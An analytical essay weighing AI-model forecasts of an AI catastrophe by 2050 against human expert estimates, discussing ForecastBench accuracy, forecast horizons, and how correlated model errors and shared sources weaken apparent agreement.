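The four forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% at launch, with a median of 6%. These figures imply a mean of about 5.3% and a geometric mean of odds of about 4.5%. How the forecasts are combined matters less here than whose forecasts are used, since the human experts put the chance at 2%.

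By October, Harford reported an AIRO figure of less than 5%. Under the movement test, a 6% probability of an event by 2050 can typically change by about 1.4 points a month if evidence arrives evenly, so this change isn't a sign of over-reaction.

The main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is AI systems' recent accuracy. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth,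 according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with superforecasters. It last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services. Despite these limitations, the Metaculus Cup results make it hard to argue that AI is far behind.

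Market prices may account for some of the accuracy. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 listed entrants scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Forecasters estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 have no comparable price to start from.

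Catastrophe forecasts also look further ahead than most of the tested questions. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, most ForecastBench questions that have resolved had short horizons. AI's skill at conditional forecasts is also less well established. AIRO's models gave an estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts. But when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and a newer test is still under way.

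AI models have also done badly at forecasting scientific progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models were right 45% to 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Every model dated the advances too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. Part of this lateness arises because the collection contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have seemed too late on average. The models were also older than AIRO's.

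### Whether agreement among AI models is evidence

Given the range and the median, three of AIRO's four model estimates for 2050 must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. This apparent agreement is weaker evidence the more the models make the same mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for the effective number of forecasts, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove this error.

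The correlation of 0.77 overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, because Spiro defines the error as the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both give 50% for each of a series of coin tosses have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. The comparison with people has the same problem if the earlier studies used more predictable questions.

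*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Errors matched more often among accurate models and among models from the same developer. AIRO keeps one model per family, but its four launch models came from only two companies: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. It chooses models by capability, which probably makes their errors more alike as well. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a similar limit for small models' numerical estimates.

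The models may share evidence too. If all four search the web for AI risk forecasts, they will probably find the same few surveys, including the institute's own. Their agreement with each other, or with the expert panel, would then partly reflect those surveys. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps when combining their forecasts. AIRO could do this, because each model submits its main sources with its forecast.

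Combining models still helps when their errors differ. Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved the score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, but adding a model specially trained on forecasting questions improved it by about 2.7 points. When Douven used regression to weight 15 models, the size of each model's weight depended on how unusual its errors were and hardly at all on its accuracy.

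Peng and colleagues compared 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench, in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one weighted pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. The weights were learned from separate data. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so some of these results were probably luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

Nobody can directly measure how correlated the errors in catastrophe forecasts are, because there are no outcomes to check them against. The results on ordinary questions suggest treating AIRO's four models as little more than one forecaster. Pooling AIRO's 6% with the experts' 2% as two sources gives a mean of 4%, while counting each model separately beside the experts would give about 4.6%. Even the 4% assumes that the models did not take their estimates from the experts.
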